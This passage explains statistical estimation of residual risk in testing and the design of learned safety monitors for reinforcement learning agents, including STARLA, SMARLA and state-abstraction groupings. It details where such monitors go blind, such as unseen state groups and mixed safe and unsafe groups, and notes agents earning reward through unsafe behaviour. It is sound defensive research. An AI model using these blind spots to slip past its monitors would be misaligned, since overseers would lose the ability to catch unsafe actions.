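The estimated number of paths was much less steady than this comparison suggests. Böhme's figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, while those after a day imply about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. Estimates of the total are less steady because very rare paths add a great deal to a count but almost nothing to a probability.

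A new path is usually harmless, like the mower's first trip across a flower bed. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, put the relevant quantities in order:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

Residual risk is the chance that the next run triggers a bug that has not yet appeared. Discovery probability is the chance that the next run shows anything new. A low discovery probability therefore implies a low residual risk, but a high one may just mean that the system's behaviour varies a lot in harmless ways. The coverage rate is the expected number of new things in the next run, which can be larger than one. None of these measures includes accidents of a kind already seen, which will continue until somebody fixes their cause.

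The last inequality matters because one run usually passes through many states or pieces of code. In an invented example by Lee and Böhme, the first run of a program visits 23 pieces of code. All 23 are singletons, so dividing singletons by runs gives an estimate of 23, which is too large to be a probability. After 99 runs, the estimate falls to 0.04. The hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program with very long paths, and the estimate jumps to 10.21.

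Lee and Böhme avoid this by counting the runs that contain at least one singleton, a method they take from Ma and Chao. In the example, 3 of the 100 runs contain one, which gives 3%. The same correction would work for a mower that crosses hundreds of new squares whenever it enters an unfamiliar corner of the garden.

On eight real programs, the refined version of this estimator had a median error one fifth as large as that of the Good–Turing estimate. If a tester stopped once the estimated risk fell below a set level, using the Good–Turing estimate would waste seven times as much time as using the refined version would, though the error is on the cautious side.

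### A record without failures

Suppose the mower completes 400 runs without entering the pond or having any other accident. There are then no singletons (kinds of accident seen exactly once), so the Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of accident is zero, even though 400 runs are not enough to show that the risk is zero.

A different calculation gives a limit. If the chance of an accident is *p* in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

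*p* ≈ ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 400 runs, the limit is 0.75%. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, 400 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the makers believed before testing.

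The rule of three can give a tighter limit than Good–Turing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that an input will expose an error, for a test campaign that has exposed none. In Böhme's first 12 hours, that estimate was 7 in a million. The rule of three, applied to 63.6 million inputs without a crash, gives about 5 in a hundred million, some 150 times lower. This comparison assumes that the inputs were independent draws with fixed probabilities, but AFL does not generate inputs that way. Still, it shows why an estimate based on paths is better for measuring how much behaviour is left to explore than for setting the lowest possible limit on the chance of a crash.

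Under the rule of three, very safe systems need an enormous amount of testing. To show that a flight computer fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, its makers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to 340 years. Similarly, if human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company that wants to show through test driving alone that its automated car does no worse needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than 11 years, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, examined this problem for life-critical software in 1993, and Kalra and Paddock did so for self-driving cars in 2016.

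Miles driven before a software change still count as evidence about the new version if the change does not raise the failure rate, but the old miles cannot confirm that assumption.

The rule also doesn't help if the tests come from the wrong conditions. Applying it to the 400 summer runs gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the share of frosty runs, which is correct for summer but useless for winter planning.

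### Heavy tails

The 200 rare dangers were all equally rare, but real hazards vary in probability. How long testing remains worthwhile depends on how much of the total probability belongs to the rarest hazards. If that share is large, the distribution has a heavy tail. Böhme notes that programs contain a huge number of species, most of them rare. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has raised the same concern about road hazards.

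Three groups of hazards show the effect, again with invented numbers. Ten hazards each occur once in a thousand runs, a thousand hazards each occur once in 100,000 runs, and 100,000 hazards each occur once in ten million. Each group has a total probability of 1%, so the system starts with an accident rate of 3%. Suppose the makers perfectly repair every hazard that they see:

| Runs completed | Common hazards left | Rare hazards left | Very rare hazards left | Total accident rate |
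|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.90% | 1.00% | 1.90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.90% | 0.90% |

The first 10,000 runs remove more than a third of the danger, and the next 990,000 remove another third. To make the same progress again, the makers would need about a hundred million runs. The common hazards disappear first, so a team that extrapolates from its first few months will expect far too much from the next few.

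Under a heavy tail, a monitor has no example of most of the dangers that remain for it to catch. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a proof that no method can estimate the missing mass consistently without an assumption about the tail. The difficulty is keeping the error small relative to the missing mass. An error of one in a million is trivial if the missing mass is 1%, but enormous if it is one in a billion.

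Repairs can also expose hazards that were out of reach before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because nobody can reach the bugs behind it until a developer repairs it. They argue that the estimate covers these hidden bugs, because the users who could reach them can't outnumber those who reach the undiscovered door in front. This holds for undiscovered doors, but the estimate leaves out bugs that have occurred many times. If one mowing session in ten ends in a muddy flower bed, the makers already know about the mud, so it adds nothing to the count of singletons. Once they fit better wheels, those sessions continue past the flower bed and towards the pond. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas claim only that each estimate is valid for the product in its current state, so the makers have to start a new count after the repair.

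### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, running a system at random wastes most of the testing on uneventful episodes. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that deliberately searches for failures. It tests agents that learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Some of the same researchers later built SMARLA, the monitor whose definitions of an episode and an unsafe state appeared earlier.

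STARLA is a genetic algorithm, a search that copies natural selection by combining and altering its best candidates over several generations. Here the candidates are episodes. The search starts with 1,500 random runs of the agent and prefers episodes that score well on any of three criteria:

- The agent collected little reward.
- A classifier trained on earlier episodes gives a high probability of failure.
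- The agent was nearly undecided between its best action and the next best.

STARLA creates new candidates by swapping the endings of two episodes that pass through similar states. It treats states as similar if the agent's estimates of future reward for each available action are nearly the same in both. It also alters a single state slightly, such as by moving an object, and runs the agent onward from there. The spliced episodes are only guesses at first, because running each one in a simulator would take a lot of computation. After at most ten generations, the researchers replay the most promising episodes to see which ones actually fail.

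They tried this on two standard exercises. In Cart-Pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and an episode is unsafe if the cart goes too far from the centre of its track. In Mountain Car, an agent rocks an underpowered car out of a valley, and an episode is unsafe if the car crosses the left-hand border. They compared STARLA with random testing on an equal number of executed episodes, once excluding the initial random runs from the count and once including them. The table gives the average numbers of unsafe episodes.

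| Exercise | Initial runs | Episodes allowed | STARLA | Random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | Charged | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Charged | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The differences are statistically significant in all four comparisons, but these agents are not representative of a nearly safe product. A third of the random Cart-Pole episodes were unsafe, partly because the standard reward does not discourage the agent from leaving the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real applications. Random testing would then find fewer failures, but STARLA's classifier would also have fewer unsafe episodes to train on. For Cart-Pole, they trained it on 2,111 episodes, of which 733 were unsafe. At an accident rate of 1%, the same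 number of random episodes would contain about 21 unsafe ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues also concede that random testing might do better in simple environments where simulation is fast.

The comparison counts unsafe episodes, many of which may be variations on the same failure. The missing mass falls only when testers find new kinds of failure. A classifier trained on past failures will tend to direct the search towards similar ones, although the other two criteria and the random alterations lead it to different ones.

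*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents STARLA and SMARLA as complementary, with STARLA used before deployment and SMARLA during operation.

### Why searched runs distort frequencies

Episodes found by a search are valuable for building a monitor because there are usually too few examples of danger. But the search selects episodes that look dangerous, so dangerous episodes are much more common in its results than in normal use.

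In the mower's original record, 5 of the 120 runs through the dry-grass group ended in the pond, or about 4%. Suppose the makers search for accidents on dry grass and add 150 runs, of which 130 end in the pond. The combined rate is 135 out of 270, or 50%, which reaches the monitor's threshold, so the monitor will stop the mower every time it approaches the pond on dry grass. In normal use the rate is still about 4%, so the owner gets 23 needless stops for each useful one. The added runs were real observations, but the makers can't use them to estimate how often accidents happen, because they collected them by searching for accidents.

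Searching can also make the estimate of the missing mass too low. The makers of the mower with 200 rare dangers have seen about 20 of them once. If a search produces several variations on each of those, there will be no singletons and the estimate will drop to zero, even though the 179 unseen dangers are as likely as before.

Fuzzers have a milder form of this problem. AFL keeps the inputs that reached new code and varies them further, which is called greybox fuzzing. In 2018 Böhme ran AFL on six programs for 8.2 months in total and reported that the estimators still performed well. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the fuzzer's chance of hitting a particular error rises as it adapts, so estimators that assume fixed chances substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level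 might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. This underestimate is dangerous, unlike the overestimate that Lee and Böhme found with fixed chances. Lee and Böhme's estimator also reduced the error in greybox fuzzing by up to a factor of ten, but its theory still assumes that the chances do not change.

Correcting for adaptation would not turn a fuzzer's frequencies into those of users, because, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, how often a fuzzer finds a bug depends on how often its input generator triggers it, while how often users meet the bug depends on how many of them do the thing that triggers it. They say their own method needs no "operational profile", a description of how often people use a product in each way. It avoids writing one down only because the volunteers' encounters serve as a sample of use. If the volunteers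 are all enthusiasts with level lawns, the estimate applies only to people like them.

Makers can get the benefits of both kinds of testing by using searched runs to find faults and train the monitor to detect danger, and reserving a separate set of ordinary runs for setting alarm thresholds and counting singletons. The ordinary runs have to match the weather, gardens and habits of the mower's future owners. Random starting conditions in a simulator are not enough, because a program that picks air temperatures evenly between −10 and 30 degrees will produce far more frosty mowing than any owner would.

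## How grouping states extends a monitor beyond its tests

The mower's monitor can give verdicts on states that no test run reached, because it applies what the recordings show about some states in a group to the others. Whether this works depends on how the makers group the states.

### Concrete and abstract states

An abstract state is a group of full, or concrete, states that the monitor treats as the same. State abstraction is a function that maps each concrete state to its group,

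φ: *S* → *S̄*,

where *S* is the set of concrete states and *S̄* is the set of groups, which is usually much smaller. Two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ are in the same group if φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂). Since φ is a function, every concrete state belongs to exactly one group.

The idea is older than its use in monitors. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes it as a way for a decision maker to find solutions faster by ignoring irrelevant information. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for reward.) A monitor has to compute φ(*s*) for every new state *s* to find the verdict for its group, so φ must be a rule that also works for states no test has reached, not just a list of recorded states with their group numbers.

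A small example can illustrate the rules. An invented warehouse robot has a speed *v* and a distance *x* to the nearest obstacle, both whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the floor is either dry or wet. This gives 200 concrete states. To be safe, the robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the obstacle. Its stopping distance is *v*/2 on a dry floor and *v* on a wet one, so a state is unsafe if *v*/2 > *x* on a dry floor or *v* > *x* on a wet one.

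### Groups defined by conditions

In predicate abstraction, the makers choose *n* conditions, each of which is either true or false in any concrete state. A state's group is the list of answers:

φ(*s*) = (*p*₁(*s*), *p*₂(*s*), …, *p*ₙ(*s*)), where each entry is 1 for true or 0 for false.

Two states are in the same group if they agree on all n conditions, even if they differ greatly in other ways. There are at most 2ⁿ groups.

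*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to monitor agents built on large language models. In one example, a household robot turns on the stove to make dinner and then goes to fetch a package. It must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three conditions are enough to express this requirement: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away for more than ten minutes. The monitor ignores everything else about the house, such as what is in the pot. Of the eight possible combinations of these conditions, Wang and colleagues remove two because the robot cannot be both in the kitchen and away from it. Only one of the remaining six is unsafe.

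Domain experts have to choose the conditions and specify which groups are unsafe. The recorded runs supply only the probabilities of moving between groups.

### Groups defined by an agent's values

For agents that learn by trial and error, states can be grouped without choosing conditions. Many of these agents estimate a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then chooses actions as usual. Q∗(*s*, *a*) is the Q-value of action *a* in state *s* if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on. If the warehouse robot earns points for progress and loses points for collisions, Q∗(*s*, brake) is the score it can expect from *s* onwards if it brakes now.

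Q∗-irrelevance abstraction puts two states in the same group if every action has the same Q∗-value in both. Values are rarely exactly equal, so Zolfagharian and colleagues use buckets of a fixed width *d* in their monitor, SMARLA. Two states are in the same group if, for every available action *a*,

⌈Q∗(*s*₁, *a*)/*d*⌉ = ⌈Q∗(*s*₂, *a*)/*d*⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Here is an illustration with *d* = 5:

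| State | Value of braking | Value of carrying on | Buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | 12.3 | 2 and 3 |
| B | 6.1 | 13.8 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 7.0 | 15.2 | 2 and 4 |

A and B are in the same group and C is in another, although both of B's values are closer to C's than to A's. Clear groups make such boundary effects unavoidable. Buckets give clear groups because "in the same bucket" is a transitive relation, so if *s*₁ matches *s*₂ and *s*₂ matches *s*₃, then *s*₁ matches *s*₃. This would not hold if we called two states similar whenever their values differed by less than some amount, say 1. A state with value 0 would be similar to one with value 0.8, which would be similar to one with value 1.6, but the first and last would not be similar to each other.

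A larger bucket width *d* gives fewer groups. In the Cart-Pole exercise, a width of 0.11 reduced 424,962 concrete states to 1,659 groups. The best width depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best actions unchanged, but the buckets would have to be ten times as wide to give the same groups.

Zolfagharian and colleagues considered two other ways of grouping states. They rejected the first, which compares only the best action in each state, as too coarse for safety. The second compares the rewards and the probabilities of each possible next state, but it needs a model of the environment, which a monitor's developers often don't have.

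In practice, the monitor replaces Q∗ in the formula with the trained agent's estimates. The agent's neural network gives a value for any input, so every new state gets a group. But if a state is unlike anything in the agent's training, its group depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### When a verdict applies to the whole group

A grouping is sound for safety if all members of each group share the same safety label:

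if φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂), then *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both safe or both unsafe.

Under this condition, one correctly labelled state determines the correct verdict for its whole group, including untested states. If a group contains both safe and unsafe states, the monitor must be wrong about some of them, because it gives them all the same verdict. More tests of that group can change which states the monitor gets wrong, but only splitting the group can remove the error.

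Grouping states by the three stove conditions is sound for detecting a current violation, because the safety requirement can be written in terms of those conditions. Predicting violations is stricter, because the states in a group must also have roughly the same chance of leading to one. A robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes and fifty seconds ago are in the same group, and both are safe, but the second is ten seconds from a violation. The mower's wet-grass group probably fails the stricter condition too, because the 70% is an average over distances from half a metre to a metre, and a mower at half a metre presumably slides into the pond more often than one at a metre.

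### The robot on a wet floor

Suppose the makers test the robot in all 100 dry states, of which 25 are unsafe, and in no wet ones. A customer then uses it on a wet floor, where 45 of the 100 states are unsafe. The results depend on how the monitor groups the states and on what it does in groups that no test reached:

| Monitor | Unsafe wet states caught | Missed in unseen groups | Missed in groups learned as safe | False alarms |
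|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the floor | 25 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Includes the floor, silent in unseen groups | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Includes the floor, alarm in unseen groups | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Groups by stopping distance minus *x*, silent in unseen groups | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

If the monitor ignores the floor, each group contains one dry state and one wet state with the same speed and distance. Any combination that is unsafe on a dry floor is also unsafe on a wet one, so the 25 alarms that the monitor learned are all correct. It misses the 20 wet states in which the robot can't stop in time but could on a dry floor. At speed 6 and distance 4, for instance, the robot needs 3 units to stop on a dry floor and 6 on a wet one.

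If the monitor also groups states by whether the floor is wet, the wet states are grouped separately and the tests have reached none of them. The makers must then choose between a monitor that never raises the alarm on a wet floor and one that always does. Always raising it effectively bans operating on wet floors, which may be reasonable if the warehouse floor is wet once a year.

Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the same choice between stopping the agent in an unseen group and ignoring that group. They ignored unseen groups because their episodes contained only a few, and the monitor could still predict correctly from the others. But they evaluated the monitor on the same kind of random runs they trained it on. On the wet floor, all the groups would be unseen, so the monitor would have no others to use. Raising the alarm in unseen groups is a simple form of novelty detection. Box abstraction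 is another, which raises the alarm when values inside a neural network leave the range recorded in training.

The last monitor in the table groups states by how far the robot would overshoot, which is its stopping distance minus *x*. At speed 6 and distance 4 on a wet floor, the overshoot is 6 − 4 = 2. A dry state with speed 8 and distance 2 has the same overshoot, 4 − 2 = 2, and was unsafe in the tests. The monitor therefore correctly raises an alarm in the wet state, even though it has no recordings from a wet floor. The largest overshoot on a dry floor is 4.5, so the 15 wet states with overshoots of 5 to 9 are in unseen groups. Every safe wet state shares a group with a safe dry one, so the monitor raises no false alarms.

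This grouping is sound because a state is unsafe exactly when the overshoot is above zero. It has only 33 groups, while the monitor that ignores the floor has 100, but it catches more. A monitor's performance therefore depends on which states its makers group together, and having few groups does not by itself make it crude.

### What the makers have to know

To put a wet state in the right overshoot group, the monitor needs the robot's stopping distance on a wet floor, which dry tests don't measure. If the makers assume this distance is the same as on a dry floor, the monitor catches 25 unsafe states, the same ones it would catch if it ignored whether the floor was wet.

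The makers could get the missing figure from physics, from the wheel supplier or from a test. If they know that stopping distance is proportional to speed on any one floor, a single braking test on a wet floor is enough. A real robot's stopping distance would grow faster than its speed, so they would need a different formula, but the reasoning is the same. A good grouping can save a lot of testing, because the makers only have to find out how far the robot slides at one speed, rather than which of 100 wet states are unsafe.

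But once the makers have the stopping distance, they hardly need a learned monitor. They could write the rule "raise the alarm if the stopping distance is greater than *x*", which catches all 45 unsafe states. The learned monitor catches only 30 because it has no record of overshoots of 5 or more. It could catch the rest if the makers added the assumption that a larger overshoot is never safer than a smaller one. Learning is more useful when engineers know which quantity matters but not what level is dangerous. For example, they may know that vibration precedes a bearing failure but not how much vibration is too much.

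### Two sources of misses

A monitor that stays silent in unseen groups can miss an unsafe state in two ways. Either no recorded run reached the state's group, or some did and the monitor learned that the group was safe. In all other groups it raises the alarm. The total probability of a miss is therefore

P(unsafe and no alarm) = P(unsafe and group unseen) + P(unsafe and group learned as safe).

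The Good–Turing estimate helps only with the first term. If the tests match the conditions of use, it estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen groups. The unsafe states in those groups can't have a larger total probability than that. The second term may not show up in the test records at all. When the robot's makers drop the floor from the grouping, the share of groups tested rises from 50% to 100%, but the monitor still misses 20 of the 45 unsafe wet states.

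Merging groups never increases the first term, because a test that reached either of two groups also reached the merged group. If unsafe states from an unseen group join a group that the monitor learned as unsafe, the monitor now catches them. If they join one that it learned as safe, it still misses them, but now because their group is labeled safe rather than because no test reached it. Merging can also cause new misses when a few unsafe states that the monitor used to catch end up in a large group of mostly safe ones.

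The robot shows both effects. In the next table, each grouping merges groups from the row above. The monitor raises the alarm if at least half of a group's tested states were unsafe, and stays silent if none of the group's states were tested.

| Features used for grouping | Number of groups | Unsafe wet states caught | Missed in unseen groups | Missed in groups learned as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
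| Speed, distance and floor | 200 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Speed and distance, plus floor from speed 5 up | 150 | 6 | 35 | 4 |
| Speed and distance | 100 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Distance | 10 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

As the groups get coarser, misses in unseen groups fall from 45 to zero, while misses in groups learned as safe rise from zero to 45. The monitor catches the most unsafe states with intermediate groupings. Grouping by distance alone also produces six false alarms. The rise in misses in groups learned as safe is usual but not guaranteed, because it depends on the rule for labelling mixed groups. If the monitor raised the alarm whenever any tested member of a group was unsafe, the single group in the last row would cause no misses and 55 false alarms.

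Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) describe a similar trade-off for agents that learn a model of their environment from limited data. Finer groups reduce approximation error, which comes from treating different states as the same, but they increase estimation error, which comes from having too little data on each group. An unseen group is the extreme case, with no data at all. SMARLA's accuracy also fell when its groups were too coarse or too fine.

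### Choosing a grouping from the data

One way for the makers to choose a grouping is to try several on the recordings. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend doing this for the bucket width *d*. They train the monitor with many widths on about 70% of the episodes, find the range of widths that works best on the other 30%, and choose the width in that range that gives the earliest accurate predictions. Jiang and colleagues use statistical tests to choose among candidate groupings. Under assumptions about the candidates, they prove a limit on the resulting loss that depends on how good the best candidate is.

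These methods are sensible for balancing the two errors in conditions like those tested. But the robot's makers can't use them to decide whether to include the floor, because a monitor that ignores the floor and one that includes it give the same verdict in every dry state.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a method from program verification for splitting groups that are too coarse. According to *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), a survey of techniques for finding suitable conditions, the method starts with a few conditions and looks for a path through the groups from a starting state to an error. It then checks whether the real program has a corresponding path. If not, the path exists only because some group contains states that should be separate, and the method adds conditions that split such groups until the path disappears. Other false paths may remain,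 so the process may take several rounds.

The makers of a learned monitor can do something similar with their recordings. Suppose they start with two conditions for the robot, "speed at least 5" and "distance at most 4", and use the same 50% rule. In the fast and near group, 19 of the 25 dry states are unsafe, so the monitor raises the alarm in all 25, and 6 of those alarms are false. In the slow and near group, 6 of the 25 dry states are unsafe, so the monitor raises no alarm and misses those 6. The makers notice that both groups contain safe and unsafe states, and add a third condition, "speed more than twice the distance", which removes all 12 errors.

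The refinement made the monitor perfect on the test data, but on the wet floor, which the tests had not covered, it still catches only 25 of the 45 unsafe states, the same as before. A program verifier can check a suspicious path against the whole program. The robot's makers have only the recordings, so they can detect that a group mixes safe and unsafe states only if the recordings contain at least one of each from that group.

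### Dropping a feature

An automatic method could easily ignore the floor too. Walsh and colleagues present an algorithm that learns from several solved problems which features an agent can ignore in new ones. It groups the states of each solved problem and checks which features the grouping depends on. As a precaution, it keeps any feature that was relevant in at least one of the problems. But if the floor was dry in all of them, no two states differed only in the floor, so the algorithm would not mark the floor as relevant.

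They acknowledge that with few solved problems, or a rare kind of new one, the selected features may not be enough to find the best way of acting. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents groupings with a guarantee that holds for a given distribution of tasks. For example, a guarantee based on dry warehouses would not cover a wet one. The paper also shows that grouping makes performance worse in some pathological cases.

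Jong and Stone ask when an agent should ignore a feature. Under the criterion from earlier work, it can do so if the states it merges behave alike in the next step, but checking this requires the true model of the environment. For the robot, that means knowing how the floor affects braking before deciding whether the floor matters. Jong and Stone list a person's prior knowledge and calculation from a given model as the traditional sources of abstraction. They propose discovering groupings in easy problems and transferring them to hard ones. This transfer again relies on the hard problems resembling the easy ones in the right way.

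The features an agent can drop also depend on what the grouping must preserve. In a small grid world with four features (two coordinates, a colour and a counter), Walsh and colleagues found that preserving the value of every action requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only one coordinate. None of these criteria is based on safety, so a feature that is irrelevant to all three can still determine whether a state is unsafe.

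### Using the agent's own values

Zolfagharian and colleagues defend their value-based groups by arguing that an agent that has learned the same Q-values for two states perceives them as identical, so its monitor can reasonably treat them as similar. This is a good argument about the agent's actions, because they assume the agent chooses without randomness and so takes the same action wherever its Q-values are exactly the same. But the outcome also depends on the environment. A robot that continues at speed 6 towards an obstacle 4 units away can still stop on a dry floor but not on a wet one.

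Buckets weaken even the argument about actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues say in their earlier work on testing that the agent selects the same action in all the concrete states of a group, but the bucket formula does not guarantee this. With *d* = 5, suppose braking has a value of 11 and carrying on a value of 14 in one state, and the values are reversed in another. All four values are in the third bucket, so the two states are grouped together, although the agent carries on in the first and brakes in the second.

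A more serious problem arises when the agent itself confuses safe and unsafe states. If the robot trained only on dry floors, its network may have learned to ignore whether the floor is wet. Each wet state then has the same Q-values as its dry counterpart, so the monitor puts them in the same group. If the buckets are narrow enough to separate every combination of speed and distance, this monitor is the same as the one that ignores the floor. It misses the 20 wet states in which the robot can't stop but could have on a dry floor. The agent most needs a monitor in these states because it wrongly values them as if it could still stop.

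An agent whose values are wrong, even far too high, can still group states usefully, as long as the states it groups together are equally dangerous. The monitor learns when to raise the alarm from the outcomes of the test runs, not from the agent's values. If the agent gives high values to a group of states but most of the recorded runs through that group end in collisions, the monitor learns to raise the alarm there.

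Testing on wet floors would only partly solve the problem. In the 20 groups where the wet state is unsafe and the dry one is safe, half of the tested states would be unsafe, so under the 50% rule the monitor would raise the alarm throughout each group. It would catch every unsafe state on both floors, but it would also raise 20 false alarms in safe dry states, and further testing would not remove them.

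Grouping states by their Q∗-values can put safe and unsafe states together even when the values are perfect, because they measure reward. Walsh and colleagues report that an agent planning with such groups can still find an optimal policy, and *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) shows that the loss is limited if the values within a group are only similar. Neither result guarantees that states in the same group share a safety label. Zolfagharian and colleagues themselves warn that unsafe behaviour can earn a high reward, for example when a car arrives sooner by driving through stop signs.

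In Cart-Pole, for example, the agent earns one point for each step in which the pole stays up, and the episode ends if the pole tips too far or the cart goes too far from the centre. Only the cart going too far counts as a safety violation. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the pole will tip too far in two steps from one state, and the cart will cross its limit in two steps from another. The agent can expect the same reward in both states, so every action has the same value and the states share a group, even though only one leads to a safety violation. In the version of Mountain Car that Zolfagharian and colleagues used, by contrast, crossing the left-hand border carries a 200-point penalty, which gives a well-trained agent a reason to assign different values to states near that border.

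This did not stop their monitor from catching all 99 violations in its Cart-Pole test. The monitor uses the whole set of groups an episode has visited, so it may be able to distinguish two endings by what came before them. The test also used the same exercise as the training, so it did not show what happens when the environment changes in a way the agent fails to notice.

Makers who suspect such a change can combine the two kinds of grouping by adding a condition to the agent's values, such as whether a separate sensor detects a wet floor. Each value group then splits into a dry part and a wet part. If every test was on a dry floor, the monitor has no data for judging any state in the wet parts, including the 25 unsafe states it would have caught before the split. But it can now detect that it has no records for the current state, and the makers can decide in advance whether the robot should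 then stop, slow down or call for help.

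## A monitor trained on test runs of reinforcement learning agents

Zolfagharian and colleagues developed SMARLA to monitor reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. The final version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2025. The researchers had to decide what SMARLA should do when an agent enters a group of states with no records.

The monitor uses only the agent's Q-values (its estimates of the total reward from each available action), not its camera images or sensor readings. The same method therefore works for agents with any kind of input, and developers don't need access to the agent's network or its training data. The agent must have a fixed list of actions and choose among them without randomness.

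### From random runs to an alarm

The developers start a trained agent from many random starting states and let it act as usual until each episode ends. They label an episode unsafe if it contains a violation. At every step they record the Q-values and round them into buckets of width *d*. Each new combination of buckets starts a group, and later states with the same combination join it.

Each episode then becomes a row with one entry for each group. The entry is 1 if the agent visited the group during the episode and 0 if it did not. The row doesn't record the order of the visits or how often the agent returned to a group.

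A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, learns from these rows and their labels. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the episodes and sorts them by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the episode visited group 12. The forest averages the trees' outputs to estimate the probability of a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a forest over a neural network because a monitor may have to run on a drone or a small robot. The forest's predictions take a few milliseconds.

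In operation, the monitor updates the row after every step and the forest calculates a new estimate. SMARLA puts a confidence interval around the estimate, and the interval is wider when the trees disagree more. Developers can set the alarm to go off when the upper end of the interval, the estimate or the lower end reaches 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues use the upper end, which gives earlier alarms but more false ones.

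In one reported run, an agent drives a simulated car on a highway. It moves into the right-hand lane, where it earns extra reward, and speeds up. A slower car appears ahead. The estimated probability of a collision begins to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14. The agent keeps approaching and eventually hits the other car.

### Ignoring unseen groups

The row has entries only for groups that the training runs visited. Suppose there are five of them (an invented example) and a new run goes as follows:

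| Step | Group the agent enters | Row after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | Group 3 | 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | Group 3 again | 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | A group that no training run visited | 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 5 | Group 4 | 1 0 1 1 0 |

The row stays the same at steps 3 and 4, so the monitor can't distinguish an agent that is still in a familiar group from one that has entered an unseen group. If the agent stayed in unseen groups for the rest of the run, the estimate would keep its last value. If it had been in unseen groups from the start, the row would contain only zeros, and the monitor would give every such run the same estimate.

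Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore unseen groups rather than stop the agent, because their episodes contained few such groups and the monitor could still predict correctly. This choice assumes that an unseen group matters little for safety.

This was a sensible choice for their experiments. If a typical safe run enters even one unseen group, a monitor that stops the agent there would interrupt most safe runs. But their reason applies only to runs that resemble the training runs. When the environment changes, an agent may enter many more unseen groups, and those groups are more likely to matter.

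Zolfagharian and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for runs that entered unseen groups, but they could estimate how common such runs are from their training data. They could adapt Lee and Böhme's method for programs by counting the training runs that visited a group no other run visited, then dividing by the total number of runs.

Even when every group appears in the training data, the combination of groups is often new. The highway monitor's 136 groups allow about 10⁴¹ different rows, and it was trained on 4,000 episodes. Most of those rows could never occur on a road, but the forest still has to make predictions for many rows that are not in its training data.

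### Results on three exercises

Zolfagharian and colleagues built monitors for three simulated tasks. They had used two of them, Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, to test their search method, STARLA. The third is Highway Driving, in which an agent drives on a three-lane road for up to 30 steps and earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane. An episode is unsafe if the car hits another vehicle. The agent can observe other cars only within a certain range.

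| Exercise | Training episodes | Unsafe episodes | Concrete states | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 2,200 | 215 | 424,962 | 1,659 |
| Mountain Car | 2,200 | 279 | 247,035 | 13,171 |
| Highway Driving | 4,000 | 222 | 115,730 | 136 |

They then ran each agent 1,000 more times from random starting states. They let every run continue after an alarm, so that they could see whether a violation followed. With the upper end of the interval as the trigger, the results were:

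| Exercise | Unsafe runs | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
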